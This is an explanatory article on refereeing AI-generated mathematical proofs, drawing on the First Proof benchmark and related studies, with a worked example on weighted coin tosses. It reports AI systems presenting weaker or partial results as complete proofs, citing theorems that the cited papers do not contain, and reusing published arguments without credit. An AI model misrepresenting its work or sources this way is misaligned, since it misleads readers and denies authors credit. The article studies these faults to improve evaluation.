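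Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* summarized the batch with a single letter grade and reported that the best system got six or seven questions "basically right". That count is consistent with accepting answers that need no more than minor revisions. If only essentially flawless answers had counted, the best total would have been two out of ten.

A looser standard can produce a perfect score. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its own harness, Ansatz, passed all ten questions of the second batch. One of those passes was for a partial answer, and the paper itself counts nine complete solutions. An AI model checked the answers instead of expert referees.

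The third batch's threshold of 0.5 is also a choice. GPT-6 Astra's answer with an average of 0.67 counts as correct, but it would have failed at a threshold of 0.75. When First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more questions than in the previous batch, it in effect treated an average of 0.5 as equivalent to minor revisions. That conversion is reasonable, but nobody regraded the older answers on the new scale to test it.

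### Correctness, writing and credit

In the second batch, referees could recommend minor revisions because the mathematics needed a small repair or because only the citations needed fixing. The organisers recorded each referee's reason. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists 28 recommendations for minor revisions, of which 17 were about citations alone and 11 involved a mathematical error or gap.

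Referees flagged nothing mathematical to correct in eight of the 17 answers that passed. Five of those eight had received the lower grade of minor revisions because of their citations. Two of the five "essentially flawless" answers, however, had a referee who wanted a mathematical correction. The other nine passing answers are an upper limit on the number with a real mathematical fault, because some of the flagged problems were slight, such as an unclear step that turned out to follow from a textbook formula.

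The separate scores in the third batch make such differences easier to see. First Proof reports that GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten questions right, but only four of its ten answers had adequate citations. The number of answers that were both correct and adequately cited could therefore be anywhere from one to four. For ProofCouncil, with nine correct answers and seven adequately cited, it is six or seven. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers also got a negative average score for exposition, so some of its correct answers must have been badly written.

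Which score matters depends on the reader. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a lemma is true can tolerate poor prose and missing credit, but a journal editor cannot. The scores are still partly related, because a referee has to understand a proof before judging it. One referee considered the UCLA harness's lattice answer technically flawless, but warned that its tangled and unmotivated arguments made it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

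## Checking the argument

Checking a proof line by line can take days, so it makes sense for a referee to start with tests that take minutes. The summaries of referee reports that Abouzaid and colleagues published from First Proof's second batch contain good examples of what each test can catch. Several of these examples come from Momus, whose run was faulty, so they illustrate the errors but give little idea of how often a working system makes them.

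### The statement and its definitions

A referee should first compare the theorem that the answer proves with the one in the question. Larry Guth's question is about two four-dimensional boxes, R and S, and a map that spreads R over S, covering it once, without enlarging the area of any surface inside R. Such a map cannot enlarge four-dimensional volume either, so R must have at least as much volume as S. That much is easy. Guth asked for a proof that R must satisfy a stronger condition when its shortest side is much shorter than the shortest side of S. Either the product of R's two longest sides exceeds a fixed fraction of the same product for S, or R's volume exceeds a fixed fraction of

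S₁ × S₂^(1/2) × S₃^(3/2) × S₄,

where S₁ to S₄ are the sides of S from shortest to longest. This expression equals the volume of S times √(S₃/S₂). If S₃ is 100 times S₂, for example, it is ten times the volume of S.

The UCLA harness proved a different and weaker theorem, which follows from standard facts. Much of its long answer was about an estimate that also appears in Guth's solution, but a referee noted that "this submission doesn't use it to prove anything". A grader who looked for ingredients of the human proof might have given credit for the estimate. Comparing the theorem the harness proved with the one the problem asked for shows that the answer doesn't solve the problem.

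*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) uses the term "silent problem reformulation" for answers that solve an easier problem and present the solution as that of the original. In an example from First Proof's first batch, Lauren Williams had asked for a Markov chain (a random process with fixed rules for moving between states) that settles into a given distribution, and had ruled out chains whose rules use that distribution. A model answered with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that uses the distribution to set the rules.

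A wrong definition has the same effect as a wrong theorem. The question on von Neumann algebras asked for a proof that certain algebras are "properly proximal". Momus invented a definition of this term and cited a paper that predates the term's definition for algebras this general. A referee called the resulting strategy "unrelated to the problem altogether". Even if every later step had been valid, the answer would have proved nothing about the property in the question. A specialist can spot this error at once, but anyone else has to look up the accepted definition.

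The referee also needs to check whether the answer is presented as complete. At least five of the 22 answers that failed in the second batch include an admission that the proof is partial. Three of the five came from Momus's faulty run, and none came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The admission can be easy to miss. Momus's answer to the algebraic combinatorics question is labelled a partial solution at the start, but much of the rest reads like a complete one. *From Solvers to Research* reports that in the third batch an acknowledged partial result got zero for correctness, so an admission could save a system from a negative score.

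### The truth of the conclusion

Some questions ask whether something is true, and Momus set out to prove the wrong answer to two of them.

One was a question in computability theory from Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński. An automorphism of a mathematical structure is a rearrangement of its elements that preserves all the relations between them. Roughly, Slaman and Kalociński asked whether there is a structure in which an effective rule describes each automorphism by referring to a few chosen elements, but no single choice of elements works for every automorphism. Such a structure does exist, and their example is a modified version of the rational numbers under addition. Momus tried to prove that there is none. It also added an unnecessary assumption and spent most of the answer verifying it.

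The other was the matroid question, in which Sam Payne and Jidong Wang asked whether an operation that reverses the order of one collection of objects extends to a larger collection. It does, but Momus produced an argument that it does not.

A referee who knows the true answer can reject such a proof without finding the mistake, because a valid argument cannot end in a false statement. Without a known solution, the referee can test the claim on examples. This was useful for Sucharit Sarkar's topology question, which asks whether every space in a certain family is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. Sarkar and two colleagues proved in about an hour that every loop in these spaces can shrink to a point. They spent another two or three hours trying to prove more, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

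All four AI systems also found counterexamples. A counterexample is relatively easy to check, because the referee has to examine only one space. ProofCouncil showed that its space was topologically a sphere, which is not contractible. The other systems proved less about their spaces, but enough to answer the question. Showing that a space has a two-dimensional hole, for instance, is enough.

### Quick tests of formulas

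Momus's answer to Guth's question states two false inequalities on its first page. A referee showed they are false by scaling both boxes by the same factor c, which multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ but the right side by c⁵.

Scaling both boxes by the same factor c is like switching from metres to centimetres, so a true relation between them must still hold afterwards. Suppose the original inequality is A ≥ B, with A and B positive. After scaling, it becomes c⁴A ≥ c⁵B, or equivalently A ≥ cB, which is false when c is greater than A/B. If the original inequality is A ≤ B instead, a small enough c makes the scaled version false.

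Guth's own statement passes the test. R's volume grows by a factor of c⁴, and so does the expression it is compared with, because the exponents 1, 1/2, 3/2 and 1 add up to 4. In the other alternative, both products of two sides grow by a factor of c².

The test takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of the topology behind the question. Passing it proves little, though, since many false formulas also scale correctly.

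Graders can also quickly test an answer against known special cases. The combinatorics question was about what certain coefficients count for a family of shapes called hooks. Mathematicians already knew the answer for the simplest hooks, so any proposed interpretation has to match it in that case.

### The hard step

An answer that passes these tests still needs a close reading, and the best place to begin is the step that makes the problem hard. A question's author can often identify this step in advance. Payne and Wang listed three steps for the matroid question: realising that the answer is yes, constructing the required map, and verifying that the map sends the right kind of object to the right kind of object. They gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of managing the first two and a 40–50% chance of managing the verification.

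ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer called the crucial step standard and cited several important books and papers in the field, none of which were relevant to the claim. The UCLA harness did somewhat better, and the referees recommended major revisions. Two of its lemmas had serious gaps or explanations that the referees couldn't follow, but an expert might be able to turn its ideas into a complete proof with substantial effort.

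Other answers also work through routine steps meticulously but neglect the difficulties. On the lattice question, Momus solved an easy case. The referees found no mathematical error until the end, where Momus used an unjustified claim to finish the proof. On the topology question, all four systems gave more detail about standard facts than a mathematician would expect, but some of the less standard arguments were missing. The UCLA harness's answer to the combinatorics question explains routine algebra such as (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

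An argument borrowed from a neighbouring subject needs particular care. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the von Neumann algebra result for groups, but Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zhiyuan Yang warned in their advance statement that arguments about groups do not always carry over. For example, there are many maps called derivations into the compact operators for groups, but the corresponding maps do not exist for von Neumann algebras. ChatGPT's answer was graded as needing major revisions. Its strategy was coherent, but its two central lemmas needed correct proofs.

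Banerjee and Bhattacharjee use the term "premise smuggling" for a nontrivial claim that a model presents as background knowledge, without proof or citation. In the first batch, Martin Hairer asked whether a probability distribution from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both. They are not equivalent. One model's answer relied on the claim that the distribution is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field, and described this as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, the case Hairer asked about. The deductions from it were valid, so a referee who checked only whether each line followed from the previous ones would have missed the error.

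Sometimes every step is correct but nothing shows that the steps fit together. Another question from the first batch, by Mohammed Abouzaid, was about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. A model showed how to smooth the surface near each corner but never checked that the local smoothings were compatible where they overlapped. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this a local-to-global gap. A Möbius band shows why the check matters, since any short piece of the band has two sides but the whole band has only one.

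### Everywhere and almost everywhere

The stochastic heat equation question from the second batch led to one of the most instructive errors. The equation is

∂u/∂t = ½ ∂²u/∂x² + δ₀(u) + noise.

We can think of u(x, t) as the temperature at point x of a rod at time t, with both ends kept at zero. The first term on the right spreads the heat out, and the noise adds independent random changes in temperature at every point and moment. The unusual term is δ₀(u), an infinitely concentrated push that acts only where the temperature is exactly zero.

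Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti asked for a proof or disproof that this system has at most one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a probability distribution over temperature profiles that does not change over time. The system does have at most one, and the three of them took four to five weeks to prove it. Mattingly wrote that the proof needed the right mix of people, because some had the idea for the main argument and others knew how to prove the estimates it required.

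Three of the four systems proved that an equilibrium exists, which was already known and not the question. The UCLA harness also listed conditions that would imply uniqueness, but didn't show that the equation satisfies any of them. Momus left uniqueness unproved and noted the gap in its answer, while ChatGPT presented its answer as a complete proof.

ChatGPT's argument used the resolvent, which summarises where the system is likely to go from a given starting profile, with less weight on later times. Let μ be the known equilibrium. ChatGPT claimed that, from every starting profile, the system has no chance of spending time in any set of profiles to which μ gives probability zero. The result it cited guarantees this only for almost every starting profile, meaning that there can be exceptions, but μ gives the set of exceptions probability zero.

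A proof of uniqueness must rule out a second equilibrium that consists entirely of profiles with probability zero under μ. The "every" version rules it out because a system that starts among those profiles has no chance of staying there. The "almost every" version is not enough, because the second equilibrium might consist entirely of exceptions.

A simple process on the numbers from 0 to 1 shows that this can happen. The process stays at 0 if it starts there, and from any other number it jumps to a number chosen uniformly at random. The uniform distribution is an equilibrium and assigns probability zero to the number 0, so the property holds for almost every starting point. But staying at 0 forever is a second equilibrium.

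The step therefore needs a new argument, and finding one was the main difficulty of the problem. Checking the final answer would not have revealed the error, because ChatGPT's conclusion was true. A judge can guard against this kind of error by looking up each cited theorem and comparing words such as "every", "almost every" and "for large n" with the way the proof uses it. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes the same fault in answers to the first batch, where models cite a real result but present it as stronger than it is.

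### Recognising a different correct proof

ProofCouncil's proof of uniqueness relied on a bound derived from Girsanov's theorem, which describes how adding a push to a random process changes its probabilities. Mattingly's advance statement lists a method based on this theorem among the standard methods that the irregular push seems to rule out. A referee who trusted the statement too much might have thought the proof was wrong and stopped checking it.

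ProofCouncil, however, had dealt with the obstacle before using the theorem. Its first lemma bounds the total effect of the push using Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, which builds the total from approximations over many short time intervals. This bound allows the push to be treated as a small change to the ordinary random heat equation, whose equilibrium is well understood. So after any positive time, the system has zero probability of being in any set of profiles that has probability zero under that equilibrium. Uniqueness follows from this property by a classical argument. ChatGPT had asserted a similar property without proving it, and the human proof used a weaker one that concerns only long-run behaviour.

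A referee can judge an unfamiliar proof by identifying the obstacle that every proof of the result has to overcome, finding where the new proof overcomes it, and checking that part in full. The rest of ProofCouncil's proof was classical, so referees could check it against known arguments. Checking whether a proof resembles the human solution is a poor substitute, as the UCLA harness's unused estimate in Guth's problem shows.

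A referee can also check whether the argument proves too much. If the same reasoning would establish something known to be false, it must contain an error, even if the referee can't find it. With "almost every" restored, ChatGPT's uniqueness argument fails this test, because it would also show, falsely, that the process on the numbers from 0 to 1 has only one equilibrium.

### How common each kind of error is

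IMProofBench has the best figures on types of error. Schmitt and colleagues analysed 39 graded answers from GPT-5.4 and 48 from each of the other models. Incorrect logic was the most common error, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a particularly high rate of 42%. Hallucinated results, calculation errors and conceptual errors each affected fewer than 20% of any model's answers. These percentages are of all graded answers, including correct ones, so the rates among failed answers must be higher.

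The figures suggest that judges should spend more time checking assumptions and implications than redoing calculations, at least when the models can run mathematical software, as these could.

Overall, 10% of the answers revealed a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept. Schmitt and colleagues think a professional in the field would be unlikely to have some of these misconceptions. Abouzaid said something similar about the first batch, telling Scientific American that one would almost say no human who knew "what all these words mean" could make such a mistake. Such mistakes make checking harder, because referees used to human errors may not think to look for such basic ones in a fluent proof.

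Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's evidence is much more limited. They derived their four categories (the three described above and invented citations) from First Proof's accounts of failures in the first batch. They then examined eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than those in First Proof's later batches. The proofs covered only three questions, chosen because earlier answers to them had contained invented citations or smuggled premises. All eight failed. A single reader found at least one smuggled premise in each, but no confirmed case of an invented citation. The categories make a useful checklist, but the audit cannot show which kind of error is most common in current systems.

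Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks an AI model whether the claim beside each one needs support. The tool confirmed five passages as needing support, and the reader agreed with all five, but it found nothing in four of the eight proofs. Those four proofs used a real theorem or a valid technique in a setting where it doesn't apply, without any of the phrases the tool looks for.

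### When the writing gets in the way

Poor writing makes errors in a proof harder to find. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some answers in First Proof's first batch were nearly impossible to vet. Litt told Scientific American that models sometimes bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

Several correct answers in the second batch were slow to check. ChatGPT's answer to the topology question used one of several standard methods to count the holes in a space, but the only sign of which one was the word "cellular" near the end. Referees struggled to verify the answer, though it still got the top grade. The UCLA harness's answer to the computability question was sometimes so pedantic that the referees lost the train of thought, and it proved things that no mathematician would bother to prove. The harness's combinatorics answer switched between two names for one quantity.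 None of the answers to the topology question or the Möbius band question included a figure, although mathematicians in both subjects rely on figures to check constructions.

A summary inside a proof can also mislead. ProofCouncil's computability answer contains, partway through, an outline of the remaining argument that one referee called "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". Nothing later depended on the outline, and the technical details were correct, so the referee judged the answer essentially flawless. Referees who find a false sentence should therefore check whether the proof uses it before counting it as an error.

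Unclear writing also reduces the number of people who can check a proof. A referee wrote that ProofCouncil's answer on von Neumann algebras was understandable only to the few experts in the area. In the worst case, an answer may make no definite claim to check. For example, Momus's combinatorics answer refers to evaluating a "ring at a vector space", which has no meaning. First Proof's rule protecting correct but badly written answers applies only to comprehensible ones, so it does not cover an answer like this.

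## Checking the cited sources

A research proof takes some of its steps from other people's work, so a referee who has checked every written step still has to check the citations. Each one raises five questions:

- Does the cited work exist?
- Does it contain the result that the answer attributes to it?
- Do the hypotheses of that result, meaning the conditions under which it holds, apply in this proof?
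- Is the result as strong as the answer claims?
- Does the answer credit the work it actually used?

Suppose a proof cites a textbook for the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on an interval that includes both its endpoints has a largest value. The book may be real but not contain the theorem. If it does, the proof may still apply the theorem to an interval without its endpoints, where a continuous function can lack a largest value. For example, f(x) = x has no largest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because there is always another number closer to 1. Or the proof may claim that the function reaches its largest value at only one point, which doesn't follow from the theorem. On the interval from −1 to 1, x² is largest at both ends. Even if the proof uses the theorem correctly, the rest of its argument may come from a paper missing from the reference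 list.

### Does the work exist?

Checking whether a cited work exists rarely requires a mathematician. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, point out that judging a technical claim often requires an expert, whereas a reference either leads to a real work with matching authors or it doesn't. People still miss invented references. The organisers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, did not discover until the final checks before publication that over 100 accepted papers cited non-existent literature.

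Small errors in a reference are weak evidence that the AI made up the source. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that a slightly wrong publication year usually comes from faulty database records.

Invented sources appeared in First Proof's first batch. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee relay the account of Andrew Blumberg, who had contributed a question in algebraic topology. Several attempts at it cited lemmas by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist, and at least one seems to have cited a paper that does not exist. A library search would expose the invented paper but not the invented lemmas, because Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel are real mathematicians who have published on the subject.

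Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's own audit shows that a citation can pass a search even when it contains an error or the proof citing it is wrong. Their program extracted 22 citations from the eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked each one up on a preprint server. It accepted a citation if one author's surname appeared in the top three results, or if at least half the words of the title matched. Sixteen citations passed and six were inconclusive. All eight proofs were wrong, and one of the citations that passed named "J. H. Ravenel", although Ravenel's initials are D. C.

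Checking whether a source contains the stated result reveals more, because it catches misquoted papers as well as every invented source. It also shows the referee what the proof is missing. If an invented reference accompanies a fact that any specialist could prove, the author can delete the reference with little effect on the proof. But if the proof depends on a theorem found nowhere in the literature, it has a gap that may be as hard to fill as the original problem is to solve.

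### A theorem that was not in the paper

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Larry Guth's question assumed essentially the theorem it had been asked to prove. The answer attributes this "Quoted Theorem" to Proposition 9.1 of Guth's paper "Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles", but according to Abouzaid and colleagues, no such statement appears there. One referee wrote that the answer "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

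The citation would have looked natural to someone who didn't open the paper. The title fits the question, the author is the person who posed it, and Guth's own solution also relies on an earlier result about such boxes. The exact proposition number looks like a sign of care too. All three referees identified the problem, and the number made the error easier to establish because they knew where to look.

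A judge should be suspicious of any citation that immediately settles a First Proof question. The organisers chose questions whose solutions were not public, so if a published theorem were equivalent to one of them, both the contributor and the organisers must have missed it. For Guth's question, the contributor would have had to overlook a theorem in his own paper. Such a citation is less surprising for an old open problem, because forgotten solutions sometimes turn up, but the judge still has to read the source.

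ProofCouncil's answer to the matroid question is a less blatant case. It cited two references for the "fact" its proof relied on. One proves the fact only in a special case, and the other is irrelevant. ProofCouncil has one AI model write a proof while another criticises it, and both can search the web. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that a critic accepted this answer even though the references did not support its central claim. Two answers to a question about weighted coin tosses also credited their main lemmas to sources that do not appear to contain them.

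### Real theorems in the wrong setting

Sometimes a cited theorem appears where the answer says it does but doesn't apply to the question. Momus's answer to the Möbius band question relied on Richard Schwartz's published theorem about paper bands, which bend without stretching. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the stretched and shrunken triangles in the question. Momus used it as though it covered any band made of straight lines that doesn't pass through itself, which is essentially what Schwartz had asked the systems to prove.

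To catch this, a judge has to compare the theorem's hypotheses with the proof's setting, which takes more knowledge than finding the theorem on a page. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe a similar error in an answer to a question by Paul Nelson. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a real formula due to Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika, but the formula is for an integral without the extra factor that Nelson's question was about. The model treated that factor as if it made no difference. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that comparing each named theorem's hypotheses with the proof's setting would have caught three of the four faulty proofs that their phrase search missed.

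Overstating a theorem is a more serious error when the stronger version is false or has no available reference. ChatGPT's answer about the random heat equation failed because no reference could fill the gap between "almost everywhere" and "everywhere".

ChatGPT's answer on Möbius bands made a similar mistake but still passed. It credited Michael Sadowsky with a smooth way of placing a flat band in space without stretching it. Sadowsky's construction is only C¹, meaning its direction changes continuously but its curvature may jump. Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver published the first smooth construction in 1977, so citing their result instead could repair the proof. The referees decided not to lower the grade for this. A judge who finds an overstated citation should therefore check whether another source proves the result needed before deciding how serious the fault is.

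### Work used but not credited

The answers to the Möbius band question show that a proof can be correct and still fail to credit its source. ProofCouncil's answer reuses the terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and the labels B, T, D and H from Schwartz's paper, "The optimal paper Moebius band". Its first half adapts parts of the paper line by line, but the answer never cites it. The second half impressed the referees with an unexpected construction from six triangles.

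The UCLA harness's answer contains Schwartz's arguments, lightly disguised, with the same four labels. Its bibliography lists two older works on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's paper. ChatGPT's answer cites Schwartz, but only as background for its second half, even though its first half is the one that closely follows the paper. Someone who checked only that Schwartz appeared in the reference list would have missed this.

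Matching labels are good evidence of copying because labels are arbitrary. Two people might find the same argument independently, but they would be unlikely to choose the same four letters for the same objects. Momus was the only one of the four systems that failed, and the only one that openly based its main argument on Schwartz's theorem.

The evidence of borrowing is weaker for the computability question, from Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński. The answers from ChatGPT and the UCLA harness resemble each other and use arguments similar to those in Turetsky's paper "Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably Categorical Structure". Neither answer cites that paper or two later ones that the referees named, and all the referees of both answers objected. One wrote that if the system knew of Turetsky's work, leaving it out was "a serious and very concerning oversight". The referee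 thought it reasonably likely that the system did know of it, because the question and the paper's title share keywords.

Readers could check the published logs to see whether a harness had opened the paper, but they could not rule out that the underlying model had learned the technique in training. The referees could ask for the citations either way, because mathematicians also cite closely related work that they did not use. Good writing did not guarantee good scholarship. The referees thought ChatGPT's answer had the best exposition of the four, perhaps slightly better than typical human work.

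Some faults concern how an answer cites its sources. ProofCouncil's answer to the algebraic combinatorics question lists the correct references at the end but never cites them in the text, and it describes results from recent papers as "standard". ChatGPT's answer to the same question proves a lemma using work by John Lentfer, one of the two people who asked the question, without citing that work. It also cites a real theorem but gives the wrong location for it.

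### Should such answers pass?

All five answers with these failures on the Möbius band and computability questions passed with minor revisions, because the editors did not let poor citations alone lower a comprehensible, correct answer below that grade.

The rule makes sense because First Proof set out mainly to test whether AI systems can prove new statements, and a missing reference does not make a proof false. A specialist can also usually add the reference without anyone having to review the mathematics again. If such answers had been failed, the error rate would have combined missing references with mathematical errors, and readers could not have told how often the mathematics was wrong.

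The argument against the rule is that citations help make a proof usable. Readers can use them to tell which ideas are new. Without them, a careful translation of Schwartz's argument looks like an original discovery, and Schwartz loses the credit. Missing citations also slow the check for correctness, as the referees noted about ProofCouncil's combinatorics answer. Gilbert, who helped prepare the second batch, wrote before the grading that "everything needs to be properly cited". Some publishers are much stricter than First Proof, at least about invented references. ACL rejected submissions for them without completing the review.

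If the five answers had failed, 12 of the 39 answers would have passed instead of 17, raising the error rate from 56% to 69%. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness would each have dropped from five passes to three, and ProofCouncil from six to five. No system would have solved the Möbius band question.

The rule is sensible for counting solved problems, but a pass in the second batch is weak evidence of good scholarship. The separate attribution score that First Proof introduced in the third batch is better, because readers can judge how an answer credits its sources and still see how its mathematics was graded.

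### How common the faults were

For each answer in the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues list whether the referees flagged a missing citation, an incorrect one or both. "Incorrect" covers references that are wrong, that don't support the claim or that the system invented. The referees flagged at least 24 of the 39 answers, or 62%. At least 15 answers omitted a relevant work and at least 13 had an incorrect citation. At least four of the flagged answers had both problems.

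Incorrect citations were more common in answers that failed (at least 10 of 22) than in those that passed (at most 6 of 17). Missing citations were common even among the answers that passed (at least 10 of 17). This pattern would make sense if incorrect citations often hide gaps in the proof and missing ones usually leave the mathematics intact. But the numbers are small, and referees who had already found an answer wrong may have read its references differently.

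The flags also cover both minor and serious faults. The UCLA harness's combinatorics answer received both kinds of flag, although its referees thought its citations were mostly appropriate. Two answers graded essentially flawless were missing a citation. The 62% is therefore the share of answers with any fault in their references, and the share with a serious fault must be lower.

ChatGPT had a fault in nine of its ten answers, and ProofCouncil had one in six of its nine. On the nine questions both answered, the counts were eight and six. ProofCouncil used ChatGPT's model for most of its work, so its extra rounds of criticism may have helped a little. But Abouzaid and colleagues saw many citation failures from harnesses that had tried to check their references.

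ProofCouncil's lead was clearer in the third batch, where seven of its ten answers had adequate citations, compared with four of ten for GPT-6 Astra, one of its base models. Both systems could search the web, so search access alone cannot explain the difference. But First Proof reports that the whole run cost $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra.

First Proof says the leading models now cite the literature substantially better than before. The published counts are consistent with that, but they don't directly measure the improvement, because an answer with one small fault could get a flag in the second batch and still meet the third batch's standard for adequate citations.

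### Answers that report the literature

Some answers report a known result instead of giving a proof. If someone asks whether a statement is true, and an AI system names a published theorem that covers the case exactly, the system has answered the question. The judge can then skip the line-by-line reading, but must check that the source contains the theorem and that the theorem's hypotheses fit the case. ChatGPT's answer to Guth's question was in effect a report of this kind, presented as a proof.

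First Proof and IMProofBench do not score such reports separately. The QEDBENCH answer that got half marks for a correct reference might have counted as complete if the task had been to find a reference.

Evidence from other fields suggests that experts often overlook citation errors unless reminded to look. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists and engineers judge AI answers about their own papers. A list of possible errors raised the number of experts who noticed false citation details from one to five out of ten, though they readily noticed incorrect or incomplete answers without it.

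The list contained 20 types of error and was based on 68 earlier questions and answers. The same experts judged answers with and without it, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of looking a second time. Ten people are also too few for a precise estimate, and none of the work involved grading mathematical proofs. Still, the experts were reading about their own papers, so they should have spotted citation errors more easily than most referees would. Giving referees a list of questions to ask about each citation would take very little effort.

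The study also shows why it matters that graders know the subject. One question was about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. The AI system gave accurate details of a test, including that 8 of the 185 microphones had problems. An expert noticed that the answer left out the main initial test and got the order of events wrong. A model developer reading the same answer noted only that it lacked detail and important information.

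Programs can do part of the checking. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) present software that extracts and evaluates the citations in AI research reports. They argue that existing systems do not check whether a source is accessible, relevant and consistent with the claim. FirstPrinciples, an organisation that tested an AI system for writing literature reports, sorted pairs of claims and sources by whether the source supported the claim, contradicted it or gave too little evidence. In most pairs, the source supported the claim. When an improved version of the system made more claims traceable to a source, contradictions rose from 65 to 86, because there were more pairs to check and the evaluation was stricter. First Proof's referees would recognise some of the failures, such as a source that supports only a narrower statement than the report implies.

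A claim that a problem is unsolved is harder to check, because the judge has no cited theorem to look up and the answer doesn't show which papers it missed. Even a specialist's memory is not enough, since solutions can be forgotten, as happened with some Erdős problems.

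## A worked example: four answers to a question about weighted coin tosses

The third question in First Proof's second batch needs so little background that a reader can work out part of the answer by hand. It comes from *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean* (Milojević and Sudakov, 2026), a paper by two mathematicians at ETH Zurich who could answer the question only in part. The lack of a complete answer made the four AI answers awkward to grade.

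### The question

Suppose you divide a kilogram of gold among several boxes. You then toss a biased coin for each box and keep the box if the coin lands heads, which happens with probability p. On average you keep p kilograms. For which values of p is the chance of keeping at least p kilograms no less than p, however you divide the gold?

If you put all the gold in one box, you keep it with probability exactly p, which is why the question doesn't require a higher chance.

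With two equal boxes at p = 0.6, each box holds half a kilogram, which is less than 0.6, so you need both. The chance of keeping both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is too low. At p = 0.5, one box is enough, and the chance of keeping at least one is 0.75. With three equal boxes at p = 0.4, you need at least two, and the chance is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is also too low.

The same examples work more generally. For any p between 1/2 and 1, you need both of two equal boxes, and the chance p² is less than p. For any p between 1/3 and 1/2, you need at least two of three equal boxes. The chance is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which falls short of p by

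p − 3p² + 2p³ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

This is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1/2. But at p = 1/3 a single box is enough, so the chance jumps to 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The example therefore no longer works.

That leaves 1/2, 1 and the range from 0 to 1/3. At p = 1 you keep everything. At p = 1/2, the gold you keep or the gold you lose, or both, must weigh at least half a kilogram. With a fair coin, each is equally likely to weigh that much, so your chance of keeping that much is at least 1/2.

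### The cases that were already known

Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz had used a similar argument for p = 1/n, where n is any positive whole number. For p = 1/3, suppose you throw each box at random onto one of three piles. The piles weigh a kilogram in total, so at least one of them weighs a third of a kilogram or more. All three are equally likely to be that heavy, so each has at least a 1/3 chance of it. Each box lands on the first pile with probability 1/3, so the weight of that pile has the same distribution as the weight of the gold you keep.

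These cases don't answer the question for values of p between them. At p = 0.3, the result for 1/4 guarantees at least a quarter of a kilogram with probability at least 1/4, short of the required 0.3 kilograms with probability at least 0.3. For general p, the same four researchers proved that the chance is at least p(1 − p)/10, which is only about 2% at p = 0.3.

### The human solution

Milojević and Sudakov extended the argument by choosing several piles. For p = 2/9, throw the boxes onto nine piles and pick two piles at random. Each box ends up in the chosen piles with probability 2/9, so the gold in them again behaves like the gold you keep. Subtracting 1/9 of a kilogram from each pile's weight gives nine numbers that sum to zero. Two piles together weigh at least 2/9 of a kilogram exactly when their numbers sum to at least zero, so it would be enough to show that this holds for at least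 2/9 of the 36 possible pairs.

The Manickam–Miklós–Singhi (MMS) conjecture, from 1988, is about this kind of counting. It states that if n numbers have a sum of at least zero, and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of the possible choices of k numbers also have a sum of at least zero. The fraction can't be any higher. For example, with the nine numbers 8, −1, −1, …, −1, only the eight pairs that include the 8 have a sum of at least zero, and 8/36 = 2/9. If the conjecture is true, the gold question has a positive answer for every fraction p = k/n up to 1/4, and a limiting argument extends this to irrational values.

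When First Proof ran its test, nobody had proved the full conjecture. Pokrovskiy had proved it for n at least 10⁴⁶ times k, in *A linear bound on the Manickam-Miklos-Singhi Conjecture* (2013). The human solution therefore covers only values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

Milojević and Sudakov think the true range extends to 1/3. Even a proof of the MMS conjecture wouldn't cover that whole range, because the conjecture's bound fails for some n just above 3k, so they proposed a restricted version for the rest. Three readers found a problem with the original wording of that version. In their advance statement for First Proof, Milojević and Sudakov called their observation more of a nice note than a breakthrough. They thought its main novelty was the link to the conjecture, which takes wide knowledge to spot, and they suspected that proving the whole range might be about as hard as proving the conjecture.

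### The four answers

All four systems submitted an answer. The table shows what each tried to prove for p up to 1/3, with the recommendations and costs that Abouzaid and colleagues report.

| System | Values of p up to 1/3 it tried to prove | Referees' recommendations | Verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 1/k, and 2/k for k ≥ 6 | 3 minor revisions | Minor revisions | $712 |
| UCLA harness | The whole range | 3 reject | Reject | $637 |
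| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | The whole range | 2 reject | Reject | $16 |
| Momus | 1/k | 2 reject | Reject | $80 |

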